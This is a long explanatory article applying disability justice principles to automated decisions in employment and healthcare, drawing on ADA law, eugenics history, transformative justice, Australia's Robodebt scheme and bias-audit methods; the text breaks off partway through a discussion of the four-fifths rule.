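# Disability justice as a framework for judging AI and automated decisions in employment and healthcare

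## What is disability justice, and how does it differ from disability rights?

Disability justice is a political framework that disabled activists of colour, many of them queer, began to develop in the United States in 2005. Its founders argued that discrimination against disabled people, racism, poverty and other kinds of oppression sustain one another, so no movement can end one alone. They were reacting to the disability rights approach, the older strategy of winning equal treatment and access through civil rights law, litigation and advocacy organisations. They credited that approach with large gains but thought it had left many disabled people behind.

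The difference matters when an employer, hospital or public agency uses software to help decide who gets an interview, a treatment or hours of home care. Someone working from disability rights will ask whether the software treats disabled people unlawfully. Someone working from disability justice will also ask who chose the software, who gains from it, and what its owners owe the people it has harmed.

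### Ableism and two models of disability

Ableism means treating disabled people as worth less than others, or arranging institutions around people without disabilities. An institution can be ableist even if nobody in it dislikes disabled people. In a working definition republished by the mutual aid organisation Stimpunks, the organiser Talila Lewis describes ableism more broadly, as the ranking of everyone's body and mind by social ideas of normalcy, productivity, intelligence and fitness. Under this definition, people without disabilities can also suffer from ableism. Researchers at the University of Vienna also find ableism in laws, since schools and welfare systems sort people into able and unable, eligible and ineligible.

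In a Missouri case, for example, a deaf man who had worked as a cook and cleaner at one McDonald's applied for a job at another. According to a summary of the complaint by JD Supra, a legal news service, the manager cancelled his interview after he asked for a sign language interpreter. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, sued. McDonald's settled for $56,500 and agreed to three years of staff training and a phone line for applicants who need adjustments.

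On the medical model, this man's hearing stood between him and the job. Disability is a defect in a person, and the right response is to diagnose it, treat it or compensate for it with, for example, a hearing aid, an implant or a benefit payment. Barnes (2019) notes in *Understanding the Social Model of Disability* that until very recently Western culture saw disability almost exclusively as a medical problem or a "personal tragedy".

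On the social model, the man's deafness is an impairment, but he becomes disabled when an employer requires a spoken interview and refuses an interpreter. The Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation, a British group, wrote in 1976 that "it is society which disables physically impaired people" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Disability*). The Missouri case fits this model well because the applicant had already done similar work in another branch's kitchen.

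The social model fits other cases less well. Fibromyalgia causes pain and exhaustion that no interpreter or ramp will remove, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Disability and Justice* (2013) counts it among the conditions whose limits cannot be attributed entirely to the environment. Few writers defend a purely medical or purely social model. Most accept that bodies and environments both contribute, and disagree about how much.

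Finding the cause of a disadvantage also does not settle what justice requires. Suppose a city spends most of its arts budget on a concert hall instead of an art museum. This choice disadvantages people who cannot hear, but whether it wrongs them depends on what other art they can enjoy and what the museum would have cost. Similarly, showing that a hiring tool puts deaf applicants at a disadvantage is a large part of a complaint against it, but the cost and quality of the alternatives still matter.

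### What the disability rights approach won

Before the disability rights movement, people who mistreated disabled people in the United States faced no legal consequences and most public places were inaccessible, according to *Skin, Tooth, and Bone* (2016). The primer is by Sins Invalid, a disability justice performance group that Patty Berne and Leroy Moore founded in 2005 and that is critical of the movement. Activists changed these conditions through protests and lawsuits. In April 1977, about 150 of them occupied a federal building in San Francisco for more than three weeks to force the government to put into effect section 504, a ban on disability discrimination in federally funded programmes.

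The disability rights movement won its largest victory in 1990 with the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA). The *Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, As Amended* prohibits employers with fifteen or more workers from discriminating against a qualified disabled person in applications, hiring, pay or dismissal. Two of its rules matter especially for automated hiring.

The rule on reasonable accommodation requires employers to change a job, test or procedure so that a disabled person can take part. Congress's examples include interpreters, modified examinations, new equipment and different working hours. An employer can refuse only by showing "undue hardship", meaning significant difficulty or expense given its size and resources. The rule on screening out forbids tests and selection criteria that exclude or tend to exclude disabled people, unless the employer shows that they relate to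 the job and are consistent with business necessity.

EEOC guidance (copy hosted by Corada) gives an example very close to the Missouri case. An employer cancels a deaf applicant's interview because it assumes it would have to hire a full-time interpreter. The employer has broken the law, because what someone needs to apply for a job may differ from what they need to do it.

The protection has limits. The EEOC advises that an employer may choose the cheaper of two accommodations if it is effective for the person. Applicants can keep a disability private unless they need an accommodation to apply, in which case they have to raise it themselves. The word "reasonable" also leaves much open to interpretation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether a restaurant does enough if it lets wheelchair users in through the service entrance, or whether this makes them second-class customers.

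### Why a new framework began in 2005

Berne, a Japanese-Haitian artist and organiser in the San Francisco Bay Area, had a long record of activism before disability justice had a name. Berne's sister told mourners in 2025 that police had arrested Berne over a protest while Berne was a student at Berkeley (The 19th, 2025). She said the authorities dropped Berne's charges because the local courts had no wheelchair access. Berne protested against that too, and eventually got the charges dropped for everyone.

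In 2005 Berne, Mia Mingus and Stacey Milbern began to discuss what they called a "second wave" of disability rights. Leroy Moore, Eli Clare and Sebastian Margaret soon joined them. Berne's 2015 working draft gives this list, but the 2016 primer puts Milbern in the group that joined soon after, and other accounts also vary. The accounts agree that the founders came from radical movements that paid little attention to ableism, and that they encountered a disability movement that paid little attention to race or sexuality.

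Berne, in *Disability Justice*, the 2015 draft, praised the "phenomenal and historic work" of disability rights and then listed what it had left undone:

- It organised around a single issue, disability, and had no account of other oppressions or of the privileges that some disabled people hold.
- Its leadership had historically centred on white experience.
- It concentrated on people with mobility impairments and pushed other impairments to the margins.
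- It served people who could obtain rights and access through the law.
- It relied on litigation and on a professional disability sector, at the expense of a broad popular movement.

Berne listed those who had been overlooked as a result, including disabled people who are immigrants, prisoners, homeless or trans. The 2016 revision added that rights-based strategies often address the symptoms of inequity but not its root, ableism.

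Susan Mazrui, board president of the World Institute on Disability and a participant in the disability rights movement, remembers it similarly. In the institute's *Adjustable Table, Episode 3*, she recalled that the movement's leaders were probably its most privileged members, and that it had a hierarchy with wheelchair users at the top. She recalled that they also hoped legal protection would solve the problem by itself.

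Berne also objected that rights are precarious. "Rights can be 'granted' and taken away," Berne said in a 2015 interview, whereas justice lies in how people live and treat one another every day. The Supreme Court narrowed the ADA in 1999, in a case against United Air Lines, and again in 2002, in a case against Toyota, so that many people Congress had meant to protect were no longer covered. Congress reversed both rulings in 2008. Berne was right that courts can take rights away, but disabled people also had a statute to defend and a legislature that could repair it, which an informal network of friends can't provide.

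Berne complained that people were adding the word "justice" to services, audits and scholarship without changing how they worked. Sins Invalid wrote its primer partly because white academics and activists were taking over the language of disability justice before disabled people of colour had finished working out the ideas. Syard Evans, who runs a disability service organisation in Arkansas, warns in *Disability Justice* that service providers may dilute the term as they diluted "inclusion". Lydia X. Z. Brown, a lawyer and organiser who spoke alongside Mazrui, counts mutual aid and collective care networks as disability justice work, but not advocacy on federal regulations or corporate practices, although disability justice can inform that advocacy. By that standard, anyone who uses the framework to assess a company's software is borrowing from the movement rather than taking part in it.

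Disability studies is an academic field that examines disability as a social and political matter. Barnes thinks it would be meaningless without the social model. Disability justice, by contrast, is a movement's framework, and its authority comes from the people who organise under it. The two share ideas and some people, but there has also been conflict between them. Berne wrote the 2015 draft for a summit attached to the Society for Disability Studies conference, and opened it by objecting that the society had made no commitment to people who could not afford the journey or physically manage it.

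### The ten principles

Berne's draft contained ten principles, which Sins Invalid has since revised. The fullest wording is in Sins Invalid's *10 Principles of Disability Justice*:

1. Intersectionality. Disabled people also have a race, a class, a sexuality, an age and an immigration status, and each of these shapes what happens to them. Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term in 1989 to describe how Black women experience racism and sexism.
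2. Leadership of those most impacted. The people who live under an oppressive system should lead the work against it.
3. Anti-capitalist politics. A person's worth does not depend on what, or how much, that person can produce.
4. Cross-movement solidarity. Disability activists should ally themselves with movements such as racial justice, reproductive justice and prison abolition. They should challenge racism among white disabled people and ableism among their allies.
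5. Recognising wholeness. Disabled people are whole people, with histories, sexual fantasies and quirks.
6. Sustainability. Activists should pace themselves for a long effort and let their bodies guide them away from constant urgency.
7. Cross-disability solidarity. The movement belongs to people with physical, sensory, intellectual and psychiatric disabilities, to the chronically ill and to others, and above all to those whom political conversation usually leaves out.
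8. Interdependence. People should meet one another's needs as they work for liberation, "without always reaching for state solutions".
9. Collective access. Groups can share responsibility for access needs, and nobody should feel ashamed of having them.
10. Collective liberation. People of every ability, race, gender and class move forward together and leave no one behind.

Sins Invalid wrote its disability justice principles for people who build movements and did not mention software, so applying them to automated decisions takes interpretation. The most useful principles for this purpose are leadership of those most impacted, anti-capitalist politics, collective access and interdependence.

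Leadership bears on who chooses a system. Usually a personnel department picks a hiring tool with the vendor's help, and may invite some disabled people to test it afterwards. Sins Invalid, whose members do not look to "academics and experts to tell us what's what", wants the people who live with a system's effects to set the agenda. Piepzna-Samarasinha (2018), a writer and organiser from the movement, explains the difference in the chapter *Cripping the Apocalypse*: "Inclusion without power or leadership is tokenism." Auditors can still contribute, because deaf applicants do not learn a tool's error rate from using it once, but the applicants are better placed to know which errors deprive them of a livelihood. It is difficult to decide which disabled people should lead when they disagree, and the problem becomes pressing once anyone tries to turn the principles into a standard.

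The anti-capitalist principle departs furthest from the law. The ADA protects a "qualified individual", someone who can perform the essential functions of a job with or without accommodation, and it gives weight to the employer's view of which functions are essential. Congress justified the Act partly by citing the billions of dollars lost to "dependency and nonproductivity". Sins Invalid rejects valuing people by their productivity. A tool that predicted each applicant's output perfectly might well pass the ADA's test, because the score would relate to the job, but it would still rank people by the measure the principle condemns.

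The principle gives limited help to a restaurant manager who must choose among twelve applicants for one vacancy. It is more useful in healthcare and home care, where need is the accepted basis for help and a person's productivity should not matter.

Collective access changes who has to act first. Under the ADA, the disabled person usually asks, and the employer responds to a limitation it knows about. *Access Intimacy, Interdependence and Disability Justice*, Health Story Hub's summary of a 2017 talk, reports that Mingus wants to move responsibility for access from the individual to the group. The 2016 primer applies this to public events. Organisers announce in their publicity the access they have arranged and how to request more, appoint an access committee for any gathering of more than about fifteen people, and do not pass the cost on to disabled participants. An employer doing the same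 would tell every applicant in advance that software will score their speech or speed, and would offer another route before anyone had to ask. Without that notice, applicants cannot know that they need an accommodation.

Someone still has to pay for access. In an account drawn from real events, Piepzna-Samarasinha describes a show whose organisers booked sign language interpreters for all four nights. The interpreting cost three times the budgeted rate, which left them $1,200 short. A defunct collective gave the money left in its bank account, and a neighbour who had just won a benefits settlement gave $250 in cash, so the interpreters were paid. The story shows what solidarity can do, but the organisers were also lucky, and a city arts grant had helped to fund the show.

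### Distrust of the state, and dependence on it

The fullest version of the principle of interdependence warns against "always reaching for state solutions", because these "inevitably" give the state more control over people's lives. Sins Invalid also publishes a shorter version that drops "always" but keeps "inevitably", so it sounds like a rejection of all state help, while the longer wording leaves room for some.

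There are reasons for this distrust. Piepzna-Samarasinha writes of people who find it hard to accept any care because care has meant social workers, child protection officers, or psychiatrists with the power to lock them up. Even benign programmes usually require assessments and evidence before they help. Speaking at Stanford, Lewis also said that laws meant to protect disabled people miss whole communities, because many people disabled by poverty or homelessness have no formal diagnosis, according to The Stanford Daily's *OAE panelist seeks to change perception of ableism and disability at Stanford*.

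Yet many disabled people could not live as they do without the state. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for attendants who help disabled people wash, dress and eat at home. In July 2025, Congress passed a law that would cut Medicaid spending by $1 trillion. Truthout's *The Late Patty Berne Was a Visionary Leader*, an opinion piece by a friend who admires the framework, mourned Berne, its main architect, and called the cuts a threat to what the movement had won. States would probably reduce home services, and people who lost their attendants would find it harder to stay out of institutions.

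Piepzna-Samarasinha is deeply committed to mutual care but acknowledges its limits. Some of their friends need twelve to fifteen hours of care a day, more than unpaid friends can usually give. Care collectives can also become abusive or abandon people. One friend did not want being able to use the bathroom to be "dependent on how liked I am". Piepzna-Samarasinha was relieved to find that their state would pay for twenty-four hours of emergency respite care, with a worker who could collect medicines and fold laundry.

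Public programmes can be intrusive and mean, but people do not have to be popular to qualify for them. So even people who share the movement's distrust of the state have reason to fight over how the state decides who gets care.

### What counts as an automated decision system

More and more of those decisions, like decisions about hiring, involve software. An automated decision system is software that makes, or strongly shapes, a decision about a person, together with the organisation and rules around it. The rules include who may override a score, how someone can appeal, and what budget the result has to fit.

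The definition should also cover the decision to buy the software. Suppose the Missouri restaurant had bought a tool that scored applicants' spoken answers. Even if the tool had worked exactly as its maker intended, the deaf applicant would have lost his chance when the restaurant chose it. The *Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, As Amended* gives this view some support. Its employment rules do not mention software, but under them an employer can discriminate by entering a contract that has the effect of subjecting its disabled applicants to discrimination. Applying disability justice also means examining whether disabled people had any say before the employer signed.

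## What past harms are to be repaired, and what counts as repair?

The Missouri settlement dealt with one man's cancelled interview at one restaurant. Disability justice activists also want repair for harms that governments did to disabled people over generations. Several of those harms are relevant to software, because agencies still work with categories, files and suspicions inherited from earlier officials. Repair here means doing what the people harmed need rather than punishing whoever harmed them.

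### The deserving and the undeserving poor

England's Poor Law of 1601 made each parish responsible for its own poor. Parish officers had to find work for people who could work and give relief to the "lame, impotent, old, blind" who could not. Officers therefore had to decide who could work before handing over any money, and claimants had a motive to seem weaker than they were. Being placed in the wrong group could bring severe punishment, since a statute of 1531 had required magistrates to whip beggars who were fit to work.

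The reformers of 1834 tried to replace the officer's judgement with, in effect, a fixed rule. They wanted able-bodied people to get help only inside a workhouse, where life would be worse than that of the poorest independent labourer. They expected only desperate people to apply, so nobody would have to investigate whether an applicant was desperate.

The political scientist Deborah Stone argued in *The Disabled State* (1984) that disability became an administrative category through this kind of sorting. A state that expects most people to live by their wages has to define who is excused, and it wants a narrow definition that people can't easily meet by faking. *United Against Algorithms* (van Toorn, 2024), a primer on disabled people's campaigns against government software, similarly argues that classification today separates the "deserving" from the "undeserving poor" and so helps to produce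 the category of disability. Even people classed as deserving have to keep proving that they are unfit for work.

### Intelligence tests, sterilisation and institutions

In 1905 Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon devised a test to find Paris schoolchildren who needed extra teaching. Henry Goddard, who directed research at an institution for "feeble-minded" children in New Jersey, brought it to the United States, and in 1910 he proposed the word "moron" for adults with a mental age of eight to twelve. American eugenicists, who hoped to improve the population by controlling who had children, used such labels to decide whom to confine and sterilise.

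In 1927 the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman whom the state had confined as feeble-minded after she became pregnant, by her account through rape. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." The third generation was Buck's daughter, whom a social worker had judged abnormal at about seven months old. The girl later made her school's honour roll. More than thirty states passed similar laws, under which doctors sterilised at least 60,000 people.

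In 1955, when Leilani Muir was ten, her mother left her at an institution in Alberta, Canada. Staff gave her an intelligence test two years later, after a childhood of neglect, and she scored 64. The score was below the cut-off, and that was enough for the province's Eugenics Board, which approved nearly every case it received, to authorise her sterilisation. Surgeons operated in 1959 and told her they were removing her appendix. Decades later she took another test and scored 89.

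Confinement continued after most sterilisation boards had closed. In the late 1960s, American states kept nearly 200,000 people in public institutions for intellectual disability. Medicaid has required states to pay for nursing homes since it began in 1965, but states can choose whether to cover most long-term help at home. To qualify for the usual home care programmes, applicants must show that they need an institutional level of care.

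### How this history gets into software

A programmer has to turn an official's judgement into fields with fixed values, such as able or unable to work. The software then repeats a distinction that somebody else drew, often long before. To get home care, a person has to score badly enough to qualify for a nursing home, even if they would never agree to enter one. Australia's National Disability Insurance Agency, which funds disabled people's support, uses a newer method that classifies people by diagnosis and demographic details to produce a first budget, which staff may change. Van Toorn reports signs that staff often leave the first figure alone because they lack training and time, and if so, the classification nearly decides the budget.

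Public agencies have the most data on people who have had to ask them for help, so a county has a long record of a family on public insurance but none of a family that pays for a private psychiatrist. Some child welfare agencies use health and disability data to estimate whether a parent will neglect a child. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a screening tool for child welfare calls in 2016. A model trained on such records may find that using services predicts trouble with the agency, when the real reason is that the agency watches service users more closely.

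Someone also decides what the system is for. If a ministry orders a fraud score, the software will rank claimants by suspicion and won't identify people who receive too little. According to van Toorn, French and British authorities have used fraud-detection systems that disproportionately gave high risk scores to people on disability benefits and to single parents. More accurate data would not change the purpose of these systems.

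Governments still treat claimants who get too much as the main problem, as British policymakers did in 1834, and they buy software accordingly. The connection is indirect and runs through policy, since no French risk score contains workhouse records. Historical prejudice can therefore shape a system even when its data is clean, so correcting a dataset may leave the harm in place.

### Rua Williams on eugenic ideas in AI

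Rua Williams, who studies assistive technology at Purdue University and wrote *Disabling Intelligences*, thinks the inheritance from eugenics goes deeper than data or policy. Williams explains the book's argument in an interview, *Disability and the Metaeugenic Heart of AI*. "Metaeugenics" refers to widespread beliefs about which lives are worth living, together with the pursuit of perfection. On this account, eugenic ideas can shape a product even if everyone who works on it would be horrified by forced sterilisation.

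Williams argues that developers assume disabled people mainly want to be corrected towards a norm, so they build devices that fix bodies and neglect projects that would change people's surroundings. When a system fails a disabled person, developers discard that person as an outlier, whereas Williams would treat the failure as evidence against the system. In a study that Williams led, computer science students either did not notice the fatal consequences of algorithmic decisions for disabled people or thought them inevitable and unremarkable. The study cannot establish what working engineers believe, though these students will soon join the profession.

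A method's eugenic origins do not determine how it is used today. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, both eugenicists, developed the statistics of regression and correlation, which researchers now use to show that employers discriminate against disabled applicants. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that the movements behind the pursuit of human-level AI also descend partly from eugenics, but James Hughes and Eli Sennesh objected in 2023 that this lumps together movements with very different politics.

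Metaeugenics is also too broad a concept if it includes nearly every preference for health or competence, because it then doesn't distinguish a hearing aid from a sterilisation board. Another, more mundane explanation for much of what Williams describes is that disabled users are few in any one dataset and expensive to design for. If cost is the obstacle, we should expect companies to adopt cheap fixes once somebody points them out. If they ignore even those, Williams's account looks stronger.

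Williams sees a place for some technology. Medical staff, for example, are scarce because of choices about how to fund training and infrastructure, and developers offer AI agents as the remedy. Williams would accept a tool that helped cover for the missing staff if it also made the shortage more visible and pushed the public to end it.

### Transformative justice and Mingus's four parts

Many disability justice activists take their idea of repair from transformative justice. People of colour, many of them women or queer, developed it to address domestic and sexual violence in communities that had reason to fear the police. An event page from UCLA describes it as a way of responding to violence without creating more violence. Its practitioners do not rely on police, prisons or the foster care system, though some use social services such as counselling.

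Mia Mingus, a founder of disability justice, also co-founded a collective in the San Francisco Bay Area that responds to child sexual abuse. In Nothing Never Happens' *Building the Soil*, she first asks what conditions allowed the harm to happen. If a man abuses his niece, a court will ask whether he did it and how to punish him. Someone practising transformative justice will also ask whether the family depended on his wages, which adults suspected and kept quiet, and what would let the next child speak up.

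Mingus divides accountability into four parts: self-reflection, apology, repair and changed behaviour. Everyday Democracy's *Accountability in Action* (2025) adapts them for general use. In its version, people examine their biases, actions and effects, then apologise by taking full responsibility, not merely by seeking forgiveness or permission to move on. The needs and requests of the people harmed guide the repair. The Barnard Center for Research on Women's *What is Accountability?* describes accountability as "a process and not a destination".

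Mingus devised the four parts of accountability for harm between people. Her guide concentrates on apologising to people we care about and want to stay close to, as VAWnet (2019) notes. North Sound ACH's *The Four Parts of Accountability and How To Give A Genuine Apology* covers conflict, hurt, misunderstandings, small breaks in trust and low-level harm. Applying the four parts to companies and states is an extension, though a natural one for Mingus's readers. In her 2015 essay *Building the Futures We Are Dreaming*, she wanted communities able to respond to "the violence of capitalism", and the United Church of Christ's *The Four Parts of Accountability* recommends the parts to organisations as well as individuals.

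Transformative justice is hard to extend from personal relationships to institutions. Someone who lives on a disability pension cannot leave the agency that pays it the way they could end a friendship. Only an agency's officials can examine their consciences, and they have often moved on by the time anyone investigates. Lawyers tell companies that an apology may count as an admission. Practitioners of transformative justice also try to manage without the state, but when a state has done the harm, it is usually the only party with the money and records to repair it.

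### What sterilisation survivors received

Governments have paid compensation for forced sterilisation in several places, and the payments came very late.

| Place | Sterilisations under the law | First payments | Amount per survivor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | about 63,000, 1935–1975, many under pressure | 1999 | 175,000 kronor |
| North Carolina | about 7,600, 1929–1974 | 2014 | about $45,000 |
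| Virginia | about 8,000, from 1924 to the 1970s | 2015 | $25,000 |
| California | more than 20,000, 1909–1979 | 2022 | $35,000 |
| Japan | about 25,000, 1948–1996 | 2019 | 3.2 million yen, then 15 million under a new law in 2025 |

Much of what these governments saved on compensation came from delay. North Carolina set aside $10 million in 2013 and divided it among 220 people, fewer than 3 per cent of those its programme had sterilised. Only people alive on 30 June 2013 qualified, so the families of those who had died earlier got nothing. The state also turned away people whom county welfare offices or local doctors had sterilised without the Eugenics Board's approval. They had undergone the same operation with even fewer procedural safeguards, but they were not in the board's files. By the 1960s, Black people were a majority of those the state sterilised, so the missing records affected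 them heavily.

Muir did better by suing, and in 1996 an Alberta court awarded her about C$740,000 for her sterilisation and wrongful confinement. Hundreds of others then sued, and in March 1998 the provincial government introduced a bill to cap payments at C$150,000 and override their constitutional rights. It dropped the bill the next day after a public outcry, and later settled. In Japan the government argued that a twenty-year time limit barred claims until the Supreme Court rejected that defence in 2024. Parliament then raised the payment almost fivefold.

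None of these sums could restore what people had lost, but survivors with a court's support or the public's attention obtained several times what governments first offered. Under a rule that the people harmed should guide the repair, the first offers would have been closer to the later figures.

### Algorithmic reparation

Monetary compensation is paid after the harm, whereas Davis, Williams and Yang (2021), in *Algorithmic Reparation*, proposed building repair into the systems themselves. (Apryl Williams, the second author, is not Rua Williams.) They criticise fair machine learning, a field that tries to make automated decisions fair by mathematical means, such as removing protected characteristics from the data or equalising error rates between groups. They argue that these corrections fall short because they assume an otherwise fair world, while an unequal society keeps producing unequal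 inputs.

Davis and colleagues, by contrast, argue that a reparative algorithm should "name, unmask, and undo" harm. They include allocative harms, where people lose jobs, money or services, and representational harms, where a system demeans a group or leaves it out. Because they begin from intersectionality, they want designers to consider how race, gender and other positions combine. They also want designers to omit or eradicate a system when necessary. Davis and Williams (2026) expand the argument in their book *The Injustice of Fairness*.

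A hiring tool that scores recorded interviews might give deaf applicants low marks for speech. A fairness engineer might adjust the scores until deaf and hearing applicants passed at similar rates. A reparative designer could give deaf applicants extra weight to make up for earlier exclusion, or could stop scoring speech. Not scoring speech is the most attractive option, and employers can already choose it without a theory of reparation. The theory matters most when an employer wants to do more than remove a barrier.

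American law treats race and disability differently here. Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has forbidden employers to adjust test scores, or use different cut-offs, by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer that raised Black applicants' scores to compensate for past exclusion would break this rule. The ADA contains no such ban, and it does not let people without disabilities claim discrimination for lacking one. An employer may therefore favour a Black deaf applicant for being deaf but not for being Black, which defeats a method that starts by considering race and disability together.

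A system that favours disabled people as a form of repair has to know who they are, and many applicants hide a disability for good reasons. If it asks for proof, it favours people with a diagnosis and the money to get one, and it revives the old demand that claimants prove they are disabled. It is also unclear who owes what. A software company founded in 2015 had no part in the State of Virginia's sterilisation of Carrie Buck, but it does owe something to applicants its own product has harmed. *Redress and worldmaking* (Zhang, 2023), which is about housing, points out that philosophers disagree about what "reparations" means. Designers who want to compensate for past wrongs could write quite different software from those who want to build fairer arrangements for the future.

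### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme allows a fuller test of the four parts, because the government has now attempted something under each. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Justice Jonathan Beach, 2026) describes how the scheme worked between July 2015 and November 2019. The welfare department's software took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights of a period, and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time. If the figures differed, the person had to explain why. Anyone who failed to do so received a debt, which the government could recover from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

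Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost his job and truthfully reported no income while he claimed benefits in the second half. His A$26,000 for the year averaged A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would show A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights he was on benefits, or A$13,000 in all. By law, income counted when people received it, so the average did not show that he had undeclared income.

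Under Robodebt, the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, around A$4,000 each, and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Nobody has counted how many were disabled. The Australian Federation of Disability Organisations' submission, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), argues that disabled people were probably overrepresented because they rely more on income support. It also includes anonymous accounts from a campaign website. One disability pensioner with an alleged debt of A$15,000 explained the error but "was told I had to prove it anyway". The agency eventually waived the debt, but by then the pensioner had suffered a psychotic depressive episode. Another person had returned to part-time work in a kindergarten after heart surgery and concluded that life would have been easier without the job. The federation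 chose these accounts to illustrate severe harm, so they cannot show how common it was.

A Senate committee heard about a disability pensioner with a brain injury whose case illustrated how staff could not override the system, according to an extract in barnoldlaw (2022), a legal blog.

The distinction between the deserving and undeserving poor shaped Robodebt through its choice of target. In January 2015 the minister for social services, Scott Morrison, promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". That May the government announced a package that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through income matching. barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) records that the royal commission into the scheme contrasted two attitudes to welfare. One accepts that many citizens will need support at some time, and the other regards recipients as "a drag on the national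 economy". The scheme used simple division, not a model trained on biased historical data.

The scheme's failures were examined late, and mostly by outsiders. The government's own lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income might not be lawful, but the proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. Tribunals repeatedly rejected debts calculated by averaging, but the scheme continued. When the first class action settled in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and said that one should usually prefer a "stuff up" to a conspiracy as an explanation. A new government set up a royal commission in August 2022, which made public thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen.

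In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) reported on six people whom the royal commission had referred to it. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled another department in 2015, and the other had misled the ombudsman in 2017. The NACC recommended no prosecutions, partly because courts could not use key admissions from the investigation. Someone committed to transformative justice might accept forgoing punishment to learn the truth, but a victim quoted in AAP's *'Grossly disappointing': robodebt victim's despair* did not. In the same report a former minister said he had relied on his department's advice, and the advice was wrong.

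Parliament apologised for robodebt in August 2023. The motion, moved by the minister Bill Shorten, accepted the royal commission's findings about former ministers, apologised to victims and front-line staff, and promised that nothing like the scheme would happen again. It passed by 88 votes to 50, according to The Canberra Times' *Parliament apologises to robodebt victims and frontline staff*. The opposition, whose parties had run the scheme, voted against the motion because it referred to former ministers, though one opposition member crossed the floor. An apology needs somebody to take responsibility, but this one came largely from political opponents of those who had done the harm.

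Repair came in two rounds. Newspapers valued the 2021 Robodebt settlement at A$1.2 billion, as in The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (2021), but that total included refunds and cancelled debts. The new money was A$112 million, including legal costs, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). After A$8.4 million for the lawyers, this left an average of roughly A$260 for each of about 394,000 people, in effect interest on their own money. The government admitted no liability. About 202,000 members of the class action received nothing and still gave up their right to sue.

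After the royal commission, two victims sought to reopen the settlement. The government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, plus costs, and Justice Beach approved the deal on 23 June 2026. The victims' losses were the same as in 2021, but there was new evidence of what officials knew. Victims who settle before an investigation are likely to settle for too little, so the order of Mingus's four parts matters practically as well as morally.

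Under the new scheme, people from whom the government took money for debts based on averaged income can receive a fixed A$1,750 without further evidence. People who never paid, or who turned out to owe at least as much as the government took, can receive A$1,000 if they show that the false debt caused them loss. Anyone may instead ask for an individual assessment, with up to A$50,000 available for psychiatric illness. Partners and relatives who became ill after a death to which a false debt contributed can claim for the first time. People who sent payslips in reply to a Robodebt letter, and whose debts officials then calculated from those payslips, still get nothing, though they went through much the same ordeal.

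SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* reported that about 125,000 people registered. That is a little more than a quarter of those with false debts. For the refunds, the government used its own records to find the people it had overcharged, and by the 2021 settlement it had returned A$708 million of the A$751 million. To get compensation, however, victims had to come forward, and those with the worst injuries have to document them for Gordon Legal, the law firm that ran their class action and now administers the scheme for the court. The government could have paid the fixed A$1,750 from its own files, as it had the refunds, though some caution about evidence is reasonable when public money is at stake.

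Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, a page from the agency that now runs the benefits system, tells recipients that the payment is tax-free and does not count as income. They must still report changes in their bank balances, and these changes could affect their benefits, so a disability pensioner who saves the compensation might lose some income. Individual payments will not begin until mid-2028, nearly nine years after the robodebt scheme ended.

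Changed behaviour is the least complete part of the repair. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) made 57 recommendations. It recommended that the agency avoid language that shames claimants and stop vulnerability warnings on a person's file from expiring automatically. It also recommended that the government consult advocacy organisations before changing the benefits system, which is useful but well short of the leadership that Sins Invalid asks for. The government accepted 56 of the recommendations at least in principle, but declined to repeal the section of the freedom of information law that shields Cabinet documents. It has since tightened the budget process and the rules for dealing with the ombudsman, and the NACC thought this should prevent the same kind of corruption.

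The recommendations about software have moved more slowly. The royal commission asked the government to consider a single legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review, plain explanations and published algorithms. It also asked the government to consider a body with power to audit such decisions. In 2026 the government asked the attorney-general to develop such a framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. By September there was still no law, and automated decisions were spreading in aged care and disability support, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026). That month Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill to carry out both recommendations and let staff override a computer's decision. The government was unlikely to support the bill because it was working on its own safeguards,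 according to her *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026).

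## Can statistical fairness tests protect disabled people?

A public auditor of the kind Australia's royal commission proposed could use the method that auditors of hiring software already use, which is to compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. This method works better for race and sex than for disability, because disabled applicants are few and differ from one another, many keep their disability private, and some need the employer to treat them differently from other applicants.

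### How a bias audit works

An auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants that the tool selected. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of a comparison group, usually the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 divided by 0.50, or 0.60.

Auditors usually set the pass mark at four-fifths, or 0.80, a figure from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, which the EEOC (2024) keeps in its regulations, enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a test works against one group. The employer then has to validate the test, for example by showing that scores predict job performance, and should look for an equally valid test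 that excludes fewer people. A ratio above 0.80 can still count as adverse impact if the gap is significant both statistically and in practice.

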